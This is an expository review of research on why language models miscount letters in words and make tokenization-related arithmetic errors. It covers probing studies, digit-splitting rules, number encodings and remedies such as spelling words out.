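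Access to letters is also useful but insufficient for marking long vowels in Ancient Greek. In *Stoicheia*, Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026) trained a character-level model on a large body of Greek text before teaching it to mark long vowels, and compared it with an identical network that skipped the first stage. Both networks received every letter as input, but the earlier training raised accuracy by 6.0 points, because identifying vowel length depends partly on knowledge of the words.

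Scholars sometimes disagree about scansion, which limits how high any scanner can score, though the limit is probably not low. In the Galician test, two annotators gave the same stress pattern for 98.6% of lines, and most of their disagreements turned out to be mistakes. English scansion is less settled. About 10% of the lines that Agirrezabal and colleagues used have two or more accepted scansions, so a test that allows only one answer will mark some good readings wrong. This can make a comparison between two strong scanners less reliable, but it can't explain why a model fails on half the lines.

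## Why do models miscount the letters in a word?

In 2024, counting the r's in "strawberry" became the best-known example of an easy task that language models got wrong. Letter counting is a cleaner test of tokenization than rhyme, because sound and stress don't matter and every question has one right answer.

Suppose a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". To count the r's, the model must complete four steps. First, it recovers the spelling of each token from what it learned in training. Second, it looks for r's in each token and finds one in "str", none in "aw" and two in "berry". Third, it adds these up. Fourth, it turns the total into the token "3". If it answers immediately, it must do all of this before it produces its first token.

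A failure at any step produces a wrong number, and you can't tell from the number which step failed. Tokenization makes the first step harder by hiding the letters, but a model that is bad at keeping a tally would miscount even if every letter were visible.

### Does separating the letters help?

Researchers can test the tokenization explanation by putting separators between the letters. Zhang, Cao and You did this in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024). They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, random strings of a's and b's and asked how many a's each contained. In a plain string, two to four letters usually share a token. Spaces or commas put the letters in separate tokens, but the separator often shares a token with the letter next to it. Quotation marks and commas together give every letter its own token. The table shows the percentage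 of correct answers over 1,000 strings, when the model answered immediately and when it wrote out its count.

| Format | 10–20 letters, immediate | 10–20, written | 20–30, immediate | 20–30, written | 30–40, immediate | 30–40, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 30.1 | 45.7 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 16.1 | 24.9 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas | 56.0 | 55.4 | 19.4 | 38.6 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
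| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7 | 96.8 | 15.8 | 81.6 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

When the model wrote out its count, separating the letters raised its accuracy on strings of 20 to 30 letters from 9.1% to 81.6%. When it answered immediately, accuracy barely changed (15.1% to 15.8%), and separating the letters helped only with the shortest strings. So tokenization interfered with written counting, but separating the letters wasn't enough for the model to count more than about 20 of them without writing out the count.

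These strings are unlike real words, though. A model can learn from ordinary text how "berry" is spelled, but it has little reason to learn the letters in a token like "abab", so the experiment probably overstates how much tokens hide the letters in real words.

In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) asked nine models how often a letter occurred in a word, using 500 English words. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time, and the other eight were right between 27.2% and 60.8% of the time. They then tried separating the letters with dashes, spaces or commas, and overriding the tokenizer so that the model received the word one letter at a time. Neither change helped consistently, and some models got worse. They concluded that tokenization doesn't cause the failure.

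They also tested whether models miscount because they have had too little practice with single letters. They split movie reviews and tweets into letters and asked the models to classify the sentiment. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the models could make sense of text in this form. But a model can tell whether a review is positive from a few words it recognizes, whereas counting letters requires it to check every letter.

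The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If a model already knows how a word is spelled, showing it the letters adds little, and the remaining errors must come from a later step. Zhang and colleagues found the large gains when they asked for a written count, which Xu and Ma didn't do in this comparison. The null result doesn't completely rule out tokenization as a cause, because the unfamiliar format could have cancelled out the benefit of visible letters, as with the slashes in the rhyme tests.

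### Which words do models get wrong?

Another approach is to look for patterns in the errors models make on unaltered words. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) sampled 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from ordinary text. It asked seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, to count how often a letter appears, count the distinct letters, and find the position of a letter's first or last occurrence. The models had to reply with only a number.

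They then correlated each model's right and wrong answers with properties of the words. A correlation of 0 means a property is unrelated to accuracy, and a negative correlation means accuracy falls as the property increases. The correlations below are for GPT-4o, the best of the seven models.

| Task | Average accuracy (%) | GPT-4o accuracy (%) | Word length | Right answer | Number of tokens | Length of the letter's token |
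|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 77.3 | 89.5 | −0.10 | −0.34 | 0.01 | |
| Count distinct letters | 48.0 | 65.5 | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.11 | |
| Find the first occurrence | 43.6 | 64.7 | −0.14 | −0.17 | 0.06 | −0.25 |
| Find the last occurrence | 32.4 | 63.1 | −0.18 | −0.13 | 0.02 | −0.26 |

The number of tokens in a word was almost unrelated to whether GPT-4o counted a letter correctly. The number of times the letter occurred mattered most. When GPT-4o had to find a letter's position, the best predictor of its accuracy was the length of the token containing the letter, which suggests that long tokens hide the order of their letters more than their presence. This effect is modest, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Token length was also not the strongest predictor on average across the seven models. The accuracy of weaker models depended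 more on where the letter was in the word.

Uzan and Pinter present their results as a middle position between conflicting findings. Fu and colleagues (2024) had found tokenization insignificant and word length important. But CharBench can only compare one way of splitting a word with another, because every word reached the models as tokens. The spelling was hidden whether a word was one token or three. The weak correlation shows that the number of tokens hardly matters, but not how well the same models would count if they received letters.

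Unsurprisingly, accuracy falls when a letter occurs more often. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that always answers "1" would score well but fail on every repeated letter. Uzan and Pinter found that models tended to undercount. The 77.3% figure is therefore a poor measure of how well they count.

The models also rarely miscounted letters in the same words, but they often shared errors when finding a letter's last occurrence. Much of this difference follows from the error rates alone, so it is weak evidence that only the second task's errors have a common cause. If two models each fail at random on 23% of questions, both will miss about 13% of the questions that at least one of them misses. If each fails on 68%, both will miss about 51% of those questions.

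CUTE, the set of letter-level tasks that Edman, Schmid and Fraser published in 2024, has a better control because it pairs operations on letters with the same operations on words. For example, one task might be to delete every "e" from a word, and the matching task to delete every "the" from a sentence. Both require following the instruction, finding each match and writing out what remains, but only the letter task requires information about what is inside a token. A model that succeeds with words but fails with letters can therefore perform the operation itself. Edman and colleagues found that most models seemed able to spell their tokens but couldn't use those spellings well to edit text.

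The control is limited because a sentence is easier to copy than a string of letters. CUTE also mostly uses frequent words that are single tokens, so it provides little evidence about rare words that the tokenizer splits.

### How well do newer models do?

By October 2026, several openly available models of moderate size did well on the simplest letter tasks. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Several scored close to 100% when asked whether a word contains a given letter, which requires spelling and matching but no counting. When asked for the total number of letters in a string, with four solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5 scored 69.8% at 2 billion parameters, 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion.

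None of the tasks involves counting how often a letter occurs, so these scores aren't directly comparable to the "strawberry" results. They suggest that newer models can spell most words, but the test didn't include the larger, leading models.

Tasks that require long counts were still very hard. In the hardest, a model has to extract the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words (2,128 characters on average in English). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, got 6.75% right with four examples, and no other model got more than 0.5%. Reasoning before answering didn't always help with the easier tasks. Qwen3.6 27B recognized palindromes with 95.2% accuracy without reasoning and 88.6% with it.

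Larni and colleagues argue that tokenization explains much of what remains. They compared English words with random strings of the same lengths. Tokens averaged 3.2 letters in the English words but only 1.9 in the random strings, which makes the random letters easier to identify. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. This is good evidence that familiarity with a word doesn't make letter tasks easier, and it fits the idea that long tokens hide letters.

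Their second piece of evidence is weaker. When models without reasoning counted the letters in English words, accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. Single-token words were the easiest, though they should have been the hardest if packing letters into a token were the main problem. Words with many tokens are also longer and rarer, and either difference could explain the drop. Random strings were easier than English words with the same number of tokens, but they were also shorter. Three tokens hold about 9.5 letters of English and 5.7 letters of a random string.

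### Can models count things they can see?

Researchers can test counting separately from spelling by giving models items that don't need to be spelled. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models from 2024 how many times "apple" appeared in a list that repeated it ten times. Each "apple" was one token. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

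Putting commas between the words corrected two of the three wrong answers, although there were no hidden letters to reveal. Separators can therefore improve counting for reasons unrelated to spelling, which is a problem for any study that adds them between letters and attributes the whole gain to tokenization.

Items made of more tokens aren't necessarily harder to count. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on lists of 3 to 15 items. Some lists contained common words and others random strings, which took about four times as many tokens per item. All seven models were more accurate on the random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points, perhaps because the items were easier to tell apart.

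The models also made different kinds of errors, which you wouldn't expect if the cause were a shared problem with the input. Qwen2.5 32B counted lists of ten common words correctly every time but lists of eleven only 5% of the time, and it often gave an even number when the correct answer was odd. Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were almost always too low.

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) tested a task closer to counting letters in a word in *Counting on Thinking*. They showed seven models one letter per turn of a conversation and asked at the end which of two letters had appeared more often. A model only needed to keep a running difference, adding 1 for one letter and subtracting 1 for the other. When the models answered immediately, they did little better than guessing in most conditions, and the last few letters influenced their answers far more than the rest. When they reasoned first, they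 recounted the letters in writing and gave every position nearly equal weight.

In this experiment the models received each letter separately, so tokenization can't explain the failure. However, the task was harder than counting the r's in "strawberry", because the sequences had 20 to 60 letters and the two letters' counts were close. A typical sequence of 40 had about 22 of one letter and 18 of the other.

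Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how far 205 models, including some released in 2026, could count identical items. They gave each model sequences of items separated by a delimiter, such as a row of a's with commas, and found the length beyond which it was usually wrong. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. The limit depended partly on the format. One leading model could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs.

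A word rarely has more than 15 letters, so a general inability to count that far can't explain why most of these models would miscount its letters. But the r's in "strawberry" are mixed with other letters, which makes them much harder to count. Dai and Fan gave six openly available models items to count that were mixed with distractors. When the models answered immediately, only 10% to 48% of their answers were right, even for counts far below their usual limits. The question about "strawberry" also requires selecting some items and counting only those, and the models often failed at this even though every item was visible to them.

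### How can a model know the spelling of a token?

Models learn a lot about how their tokens are spelled, which some researchers call the "spelling miracle." Uzan and Pinter report that Itzhak and Levy (2022) found that models with subword tokens could recover correct spellings. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) trained probes to detect individual letters in token embeddings and attributed the probes' success to tokenizers splitting related strings differently.

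Splitting a word differently, such as "Farther" into "F", "art" and "her", could help a model learn its spelling because training gives the pieces and the whole word related representations. Short tokens like "F" then tie the pieces to single letters. Grammar also provides clues, since a token used as an English adverb probably ends in "ly".

None of this gives the model a list of letters to read from left to right. An embedding may encode whether a word contains an "r" but not how many times or where, so a model can correctly say that the letter is present and still miscount it. This fits the CharBench results, where models did worse on questions about letter positions than on questions about letter counts.

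### Do models find the right count and then discard it?

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that models often work out the right number and then suppress it. They studied six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, all released in 2024, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. They used 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and took the model's most likely next token as its answer. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing among the three would score 33%.

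The base models scored close to that. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", and Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers. Instruction tuning raised accuracy only to about 40%, and larger models did no better. Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, had scored 71.7% at counting letters in CharBench. The balanced answers probably explain much of the difference, because they remove the advantage of always saying "1". They also undermine the findings that accuracy was lower for words with more tokens and for vowels, since fewer questions about longer words and vowels have "1" as the answer.

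Datta and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the model's internal activity how many times a letter occurs in a word. They tested the probes on words outside the training set, so the probes couldn't have memorized the answers. In Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy was above 90% in the early layers for single tokens and above 80% at the last token of the word. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, accuracy fell below 80% in every layer. The probes could read the counts even when the model's answer was wrong.

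To find out what happened to this information, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer as if the network ended there. It shows which answer the model would favor at each depth. They measured how far the right answer lagged behind the answer the model eventually gave:

gap = P(answer given) − P(right answer)

The gap widened sharply at the end of the network. In Qwen2.5 3B, the last two layers added about 21 percentage points, split between their attention heads and the blocks that process each token separately. In Llama 3.2 3B, the per-token block in the last layer added about 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues conclude that these late components suppress the right answer in favor of a simpler strategy, such as always answering "1".

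This is strong evidence that the models had a lot of information about spelling, but much weaker evidence that they had counted. Each probe was trained for one letter, on prompts that were all about that letter, so the probe for "r" didn't have to identify which letter to count, although the model did. A probe could succeed by detecting stored information about the word, such as that "berry" contains two r's, even if the model never selected that information as the answer. A simple check would be to test whether the "r" probe can still recover the number of r's when the question is about b's. If it did so just as well, it would be detecting spelling rather than the model's answer.

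The test is also easier for some letters. Few words contain two q's, so a probe for "q" presumably only has to detect whether the letter is present. Averages over the alphabet combine easy letters like this with harder ones like "e".

The evidence for suppression has a different weakness. Datta and colleagues measured the gap only on questions that the model got wrong. On those questions the wrong answer is ahead by the end, so some layer must have put it there. If a model tends to answer "1" and its last layers make it more confident, the gap will widen whenever "1" is wrong, even if the model never had the right answer. The same layers would help whenever "1" is right. To distinguish this tendency from suppression, we would need the same measurement on questions the model answered correctly.

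They also copied internal activity between prompts that differed in the word or the letter. When they copied the activity of one attention head in Qwen's last layer from a prompt the model had handled well, the right answer became less likely. This supports the idea of suppression, but the evidence comes from a single head, and they didn't remove the late components to see whether the right answers came back.

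### What happens when researchers intervene?

Venkatesh did try removal on the lists of repeated words. A probe could read the length of the list from nearly every layer, but a block near the end of the network seemed to write the wrong number. In Llama 3.2 1B, deleting that block's output never produced the right answer for lists of 9 to 15 words, and it changed a correct answer of 8 to 7. In Llama 3.2 3B, replacing the block's output with its average output on lists of different words worked much better. The model then answered correctly for lists of 8, 9 and 11 words, and was off by one for 10, 12 and 15.

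So a late block can do harm in one model, while removing one from a smaller model in the same family uncovers nothing. The probe may also have detected position rather than a count. The lists contained only the repeated word, so the number of repetitions always equaled the length of the list, and a model has to track position anyway.

Ait Hou and colleagues found a similar lack of generality. When a model miscounted a list, a probe could still read the right number 85% to 96% of the time. They tried to recover that number by reversing and halving the output of a late block. On new lists of odd length, this corrected 20% to 25% of the errors in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which made the same kind of mistake. Across all lengths, the change corrected 84 of one Qwen model's answers and spoiled 182. If the block had only been suppressing a correct count, the change should not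 have spoiled so many right answers.

A model may represent the count in a form that its output step can't use, as Garcia (2026) argues in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* for several counting tasks, including letters. The output step scores each token by comparing the model's internal activity with a direction for that token. In Qwen3 8B, the direction from which a probe could read the count was almost perpendicular to the directions for the digits, with a cosine of at most 0.032. This shows that the output step doesn't read the count from that direction, but it isn't evidence of any special obstacle, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

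Garcia then retrained only the output directions for the nine digits. Accuracy rose to between 60.7% and 100%, depending on the task, when the model had to choose among digits, but on the main task, counting things mentioned in a passage, it was 0% when the model could write anything. Training nine output directions on labelled examples is very close to training a probe at the last layer, so the success with digits mostly confirms that a probe can read the number. Retraining the attention heads increased how often the model wrote the right answer on the main task, from 7.2% to about 96%. But that much training could have taught the model to count as well as helping it use a count it already had.

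The most direct test is to change the count that the probe reads and see whether the answer changes too. Dai and Fan did this in six models that were counting identical items. When they edited the count at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the answer almost never changed, so the model wasn't using the number the probe read there. When they instead shifted the count at every item, starting from the middle layers, three of the models didn't respond. In the other three, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of shift, so some of what the probe read did contribute to the answer.

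Nobody has reported the equivalent experiment for letters, which would change a model's internal record of how many r's "strawberry" contains, without changing the word, and check whether the answer changes to match. Until someone does, the readable counts that Datta and colleagues found are best understood as knowledge of spelling. That knowledge is enough to reject the idea that these models miscount because they cannot access the letters. They more likely fail at matching the letters or tallying the matches, since models also fail at both when tokenization hides no letters.

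## How does the way numbers are split affect arithmetic?

A tokenizer can split two numbers in a way that makes them harder to add, even though their digits, in order, contain everything needed to add them. The table shows the chunks for 12345678 + 1234567 = 13580245 when the numbers are cut every three digits from the left, and when they are cut every three digits from the right, which is where people put commas.

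| Split | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 123 456 78 | 123 456 7 | 135 802 45 |
| From the right | 12 345 678 | 1 234 567 | 13 580 245 |

When numbers are split from the right, chunks in the same column have the same place value (millions, thousands, ones), so a model can add them column by column. In 12,345,678 + 1,234,567, the ones column is 678 + 567 = 1,245, which gives 245 and a carry of 1. The thousands column is 345 + 234 + 1 = 580, with nothing to carry, and the millions column is 12 + 1 = 13. The sum is 13,580,245.

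With the split from the left, both numbers begin with the token 123, which stands for 12,300,000 in one and 1,230,000 in the other. Before a model can find the carry and produce the chunks of the sum, it has to regroup the second number as 12, 345 and 67, where 345 and 67 each combine digits from two tokens. Then 78 + 67 = 145, which gives 45 and a carry of 1. The carry still moves one chunk to the left, so the next chunk is 456 + 345 + 1 = 802, and the last is 123 + 12 = 135.

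A second difficulty remains with either split. Carries move from right to left, but a model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to account for a carry before it writes the lower digits that produce it.

### Commas and other formats

GPT-3's tokenizer was less regular than either split. Like GPT-2's, it kept some three-digit numbers whole and cut others in two. In 2020 users found that adding commas to long numbers raised GPT-3's accuracy several-fold, which supported Branwen's wider hypothesis that tokenization was hiding abilities. But the commas could have helped because they line up digits by place value, because they make the chunks more regular, or because they are common in ordinary text.

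Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) compared number formats more carefully in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*. They fine-tuned a 220-million-parameter version of T5, a pretrained model, on 1,000 additions in each format.

| Format | How 832 looks | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 832 | Poor at 2 digits, 0% from 5 digits |
| Spaces | 8 3 2 | Falls with length, 0% at 15 digits |
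| Spaces and leading zeros | 0 8 3 2 | About 20% at 15 digits |
| Words | eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits, fails at 20 |
| Place markers | 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |

Spaces give every digit its own token, but the model still has to count the digits to the right of an 8 to work out that it means 800. Place markers give each digit's place value directly. So the ordinary format hid both the digits inside each token and their place values from the model.

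The format mainly affected how many examples T5 needed. With far more training, on 10 million examples, it added numbers of up to 30 digits with over 99.9% accuracy in nearly every format, and with 97.9% accuracy in ordinary digits.

Even with place markers, the models didn't learn a method that works at any length. Models trained on numbers of up to 15 digits scored zero on 20-digit sums. A larger model, trained on up to 30 digits and tested on 60, wrote the markers correctly from 10e60 down to 10e38 and then skipped to 10e27.

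### From the left or from the right?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every string of one to three digits, and their tokenizer split longer numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) added commas so that the groups started from the right. It gave the March 2023 versions of both models eight solved examples, then had them add two numbers of 7 to 9 digits each. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

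GPT-3.5 did about as well when Singh and Strouse replaced the commas with spaces, periods, dollar signs or number signs, as in 8#302#080. Hardly anyone writes numbers that way, so the models probably didn't do better only because numbers with commas are common in training data. Separators also add tokens, which give a model more computation, but the extra tokens don't seem to explain the improvement either, because adding the same number of separators counting from the left didn't help and often made results worse.

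These controls show that the comma isn't essential, but familiar groups of digits may still have helped the model. In its training text, 8,302,080 would have had 8, 302 and 080 as separate tokens. When the separators were placed from the left, GPT-3.5 sometimes added zeros to the end of a number, which suggests that it had learned the usual grouping.

GPT-3.5's errors are harder to explain by familiarity. In a larger set of 1,300 sums, when the numbers were written without commas, it got about 94% right if the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added. It got only 8.25% right if a final carry made the answer longer than both. One such sum, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, splits as follows.

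| | Tokens |
|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 |

The chunks of the two numbers line up with each other, but the sum has an extra digit, so its chunks don't line up with theirs. On sums like this, GPT-3.5 nearly always got the first three digits right and the fourth, where the second output token begins, wrong. A general lack of practice with numbers without commas wouldn't produce such a specific error.

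This also means that 12345678 + 1234567 was probably not a hard sum for GPT-3.5. Its two numbers are misaligned, but the answer has eight digits, so it lines up with the longer one. Accuracy fell most when the answer lined up with neither number.

The number of carries made no clear difference to accuracy. But almost all the remaining errors were off by one, and nearly all of those were in the last digit of an output token, where a carry from the next token is added. GPT-3.5 seems to have handled carries within tokens well but occasionally missed one between tokens.

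GPT-3.5 could also correct the alignment on its own. When the solved examples rewrote the problem with commas before answering, the model did nearly as well as when the original problem had commas. Asking for commas only in the answer helped less. The model could therefore regroup the digits and add them, but didn't reliably do both in one step.

### How do newer tokenizers treat digits?

Developers have mostly replaced irregular splitting with one of two fixed rules.

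| Rule | 12345678 becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen, Gemma |
| Threes from the left | 123 456 78 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5, gpt-oss, Llama 3 |

Giving each digit its own token prevents misgrouping, but numbers can then take up to three times as many tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments from 2024 in which single-digit tokens consistently gave better arithmetic.

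For very long numbers, the advantage is less clear. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from 2024 and 2025 on sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits each, with instructions to write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which left no shorter token at the end.

Many wrong answers matched the result of shifting one number sideways before adding. The shift was most often three digits for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, and one digit for the Gemini models. Opus 4.1's token counts suggest that it used groups of three, and Gemini 2.5's suggest single digits, so in each case the most common shift was one token. The single-digit models made more of these errors overall. A 100-digit number takes 100 tokens when split into single digits and 34 when split into threes, so the single-digit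 split creates more places where the numbers can be misaligned.

The other common error was a wrong carry in a borderline column, where the digits add up to 9 or 10. This error comes mainly from writing the answer from left to right. In 12345678 + 1234567, the thousands digits add up to 9, which becomes 10 only because the hundreds carry. A model writing one digit at a time must therefore use the digits two columns to the right to determine whether the ten-thousands digit is 7 or 8. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that models use only one digit of lookahead, so they miss carries that start farther away.

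Bie and colleagues found that these carrying errors were roughly independent of one another. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability p, its chance of getting all n right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 75-digit sum has about 15 such columns, so an error rate of 2% per column would make about a quarter of the answers wrong. Misalignment and borderline carries together accounted for 87.9% of Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

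### Does the input matter more, or the answer?

A tokenizer splits the numbers in the answer as well as those in the question. A model that writes 578 as one token has to work out all three digits in a single forward pass, while one that writes each digit as a separate token can use three passes. In training, the first model also gets no partial credit for predicting 579, even though the first two digits are correct.

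In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) separated the two effects by training small models on three-digit sums with every combination of input and answer tokenization. They reversed the digits so that carries moved in the same direction as the writing. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best checkpoints (saved versions from training) for each combination.

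| Input | Answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% |
| Single digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% |

Models that answered in single digits learned quickly and reliably, whichever input they received, but models that answered in whole numbers did not. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that how the answer is split causes the difference and that the input hardly matters. That fits the course of training, but the accuracies in the table don't fully support it, because splitting the input into digits raised accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9% when the answer was a whole number.

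The result also complicates comparisons between models, because models with different tokenizers have learned different tasks. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 83 compared models across the two kinds of splitting without mentioning the difference.

### Encodings made for numbers

Some researchers give each number a single token and put its value into the embedding. xVal multiplies one learned embedding by the number, so numbers that differ only in their last digits get almost identical embeddings. FoNE represents a number as positions on circles of different sizes. Adding then means moving around each circle, with no separate carrying step, though multiplication has no similar shortcut. On a circle with ten steps, 8 + 7 goes once around and ends at 5, and on one with a hundred steps, 78 + 67 ends at 45.

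Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, proposed BitTokens, which represent a number using the 64 bits in which computers normally store a decimal number, plus the bits of its reciprocal (1 divided by the number) to make division easier. They trained models with 117 million parameters on several number tasks and ordinary text, and measured how many answers were exactly right.

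| Encoding | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of up to three digits | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% |
| Single digits | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| xVal | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| FoNE | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

The choice of encoding mattered far more for multiplication and division than for addition. BitTokens did much worse than ordinary digits at averaging a list of numbers, even when a model trained only on that task. Kreitner and colleagues attribute this to the model having to compute the answer in a single forward pass, since a model that writes digits can spread the work over several. Nobody has yet shown that BitTokens work as well in a large model.

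*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) reports a more extreme result. When the digits were laid out so that each step of long multiplication involved only neighboring cells, a model with 321 parameters multiplied perfectly, even for numbers 683 times as long as those in its training. The layout accounts for much of this success, which shows how much of the difficulty can come from the format.

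### Reasoning and calculators

The way numbers are split matters much less to most users now that models can reason in writing and use calculators. Kreitner and colleagues tested leading models from 2025 on numbers with up to 15 significant digits, using both the least and the most reasoning each model allowed.

| Model | Reasoning | Addition | Multiplication | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
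| GPT-5 | Minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% | 21 |
| GPT-5 | Maximal | 98.4% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Maximal | 91.0% | 42.2% | 11,901 |

With the same tokenizer, chain of thought raised GPT-5's multiplication accuracy nearly sevenfold but used about 400 times as many tokens. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but couldn't check whether the private ones complied. The table also shows that splitting numbers into single digits doesn't guarantee better results, since Gemini 2.5 Pro does this and GPT-5 doesn't, though the two models differ in many other ways.

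Using a calculator takes fewer resources. In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on long sums when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the code or from miscopying the result. *IGC* (2025) instead builds the calculator into the model, Llama 3.1 8B. The split still matters there, because the calculator has to work out each digit's place value from chunks that start at the left.

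*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the tokenization of numbers a persistent bottleneck. That description fits models that have to answer immediately or process large tables with little compute, but not mathematics in general, since models were winning medals at international mathematics competitions while still making mistakes in long addition.

### Why is rhyme different?

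Commas, spaces or place markers can give a model all the information it needs about two numbers, but not the procedure for adding them. A model that fails with one format and succeeds with another, as GPT-3.5 did, must already have learned most of that procedure.

No respelling of ordinary text does the same for rhyme. Separating the letters of a word still doesn't show how it sounds. IPA does, but a user who writes the IPA gives away much of the knowledge being tested, and a model can write it only if it already knows how the words sound.

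Memorization helps much more with rhyme than with arithmetic, since a model has to memorize only one rhyme class for each word. It can also easily memorize the digits in each number token, since there are only 1,110 strings of one to three digits. But there are 81 trillion ordered pairs of seven-digit numbers, so it can't memorize their sums and has to learn a procedure that works on pairs it has never seen.

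## What makes the difficulty go away?

Users can change how a model works through a problem. Developers can also change its training, its embeddings or the unit of text it reads.

| What changes | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The working | Spelling a word out before answering | More tokens per answer |
| The training | Practice at counting letters | Examples for each skill |
| The embeddings | Adding a token's letters to its embedding | Training a new model |
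| The input unit | Reading bytes instead of tokens | More computation for the same text |

### Spelling the word out

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 9B, an open model from 2024, in *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer*. It correctly spelled 97.4% of 814 single-token words, yet it often answered "yes" when asked whether a word contained a letter that wasn't there. For some letters, these wrong answers outnumbered correct "yes" answers by more than ten to one. GPT-4o had a similar problem with editing. When asked to insert "a" after every "e" in "intelligence", it wrote "intellaigenca".

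Xiong and colleagues' remedy has the model write the word as separate letters, edit them, and then join them up again:

- i n t e l l i g e n c e
- i n t e a l l i g e a n c e a
- intealligeancea

Suppose a model is asked to add an "a" after each "e" in a word. If it answers immediately, it has to recall the spelling, make the change and find tokens for a string it has probably never seen, all at once. Once it has spelled the word out, it can copy the letters one at a time and add an "a" after each "e". Spelling the word out moves knowledge from the model's parameters into its input, so it can't help with a token whose spelling the model never learned.

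Xiong and colleagues tested this on the 1,000 most common English words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when they showed the model four solved examples, asked it to reason step by step, or had it spell the word out as above.

| Model | Insert: examples | Insert: step by step | Insert: spelled out | Delete: step by step | Delete: spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16.2 | 5.0 | 89.8 | 85.0 | 94.8 |
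| GPT-4o mini | 40.4 | 46.2 | 81.3 | 88.1 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.1 | 12.4 | 63.8 | 50.4 | 72.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.0 | 10.2 | 51.0 | 58.4 | 76.9 |

Asking a model to spell the word helped much more than a general request for a chain of thought. Even the right steps don't guarantee the right answer. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B spelled out "hello", correctly found that none of its five letters was an "a", and then concluded that "a" was the fifth letter.

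Hidden letters can't fully explain the large gains on insertion. GPT-3.5 deleted letters correctly 85.0% of the time without the special method, and to do that it had to find them. It may have misinterpreted the instruction to insert a letter, and breaking the task into clear steps would have helped with that too.

The last step, joining the letters back into a word, was the weakest. In one test, the spelling was right 99.3% of the time, the edited letters 89.6%, and the final word 63.6%. Models tended to "correct" strange results, for example by turning "moviesq" back into "movies". Spelling out a single word takes a few dozen tokens, but doing the same for a page of text would take thousands.

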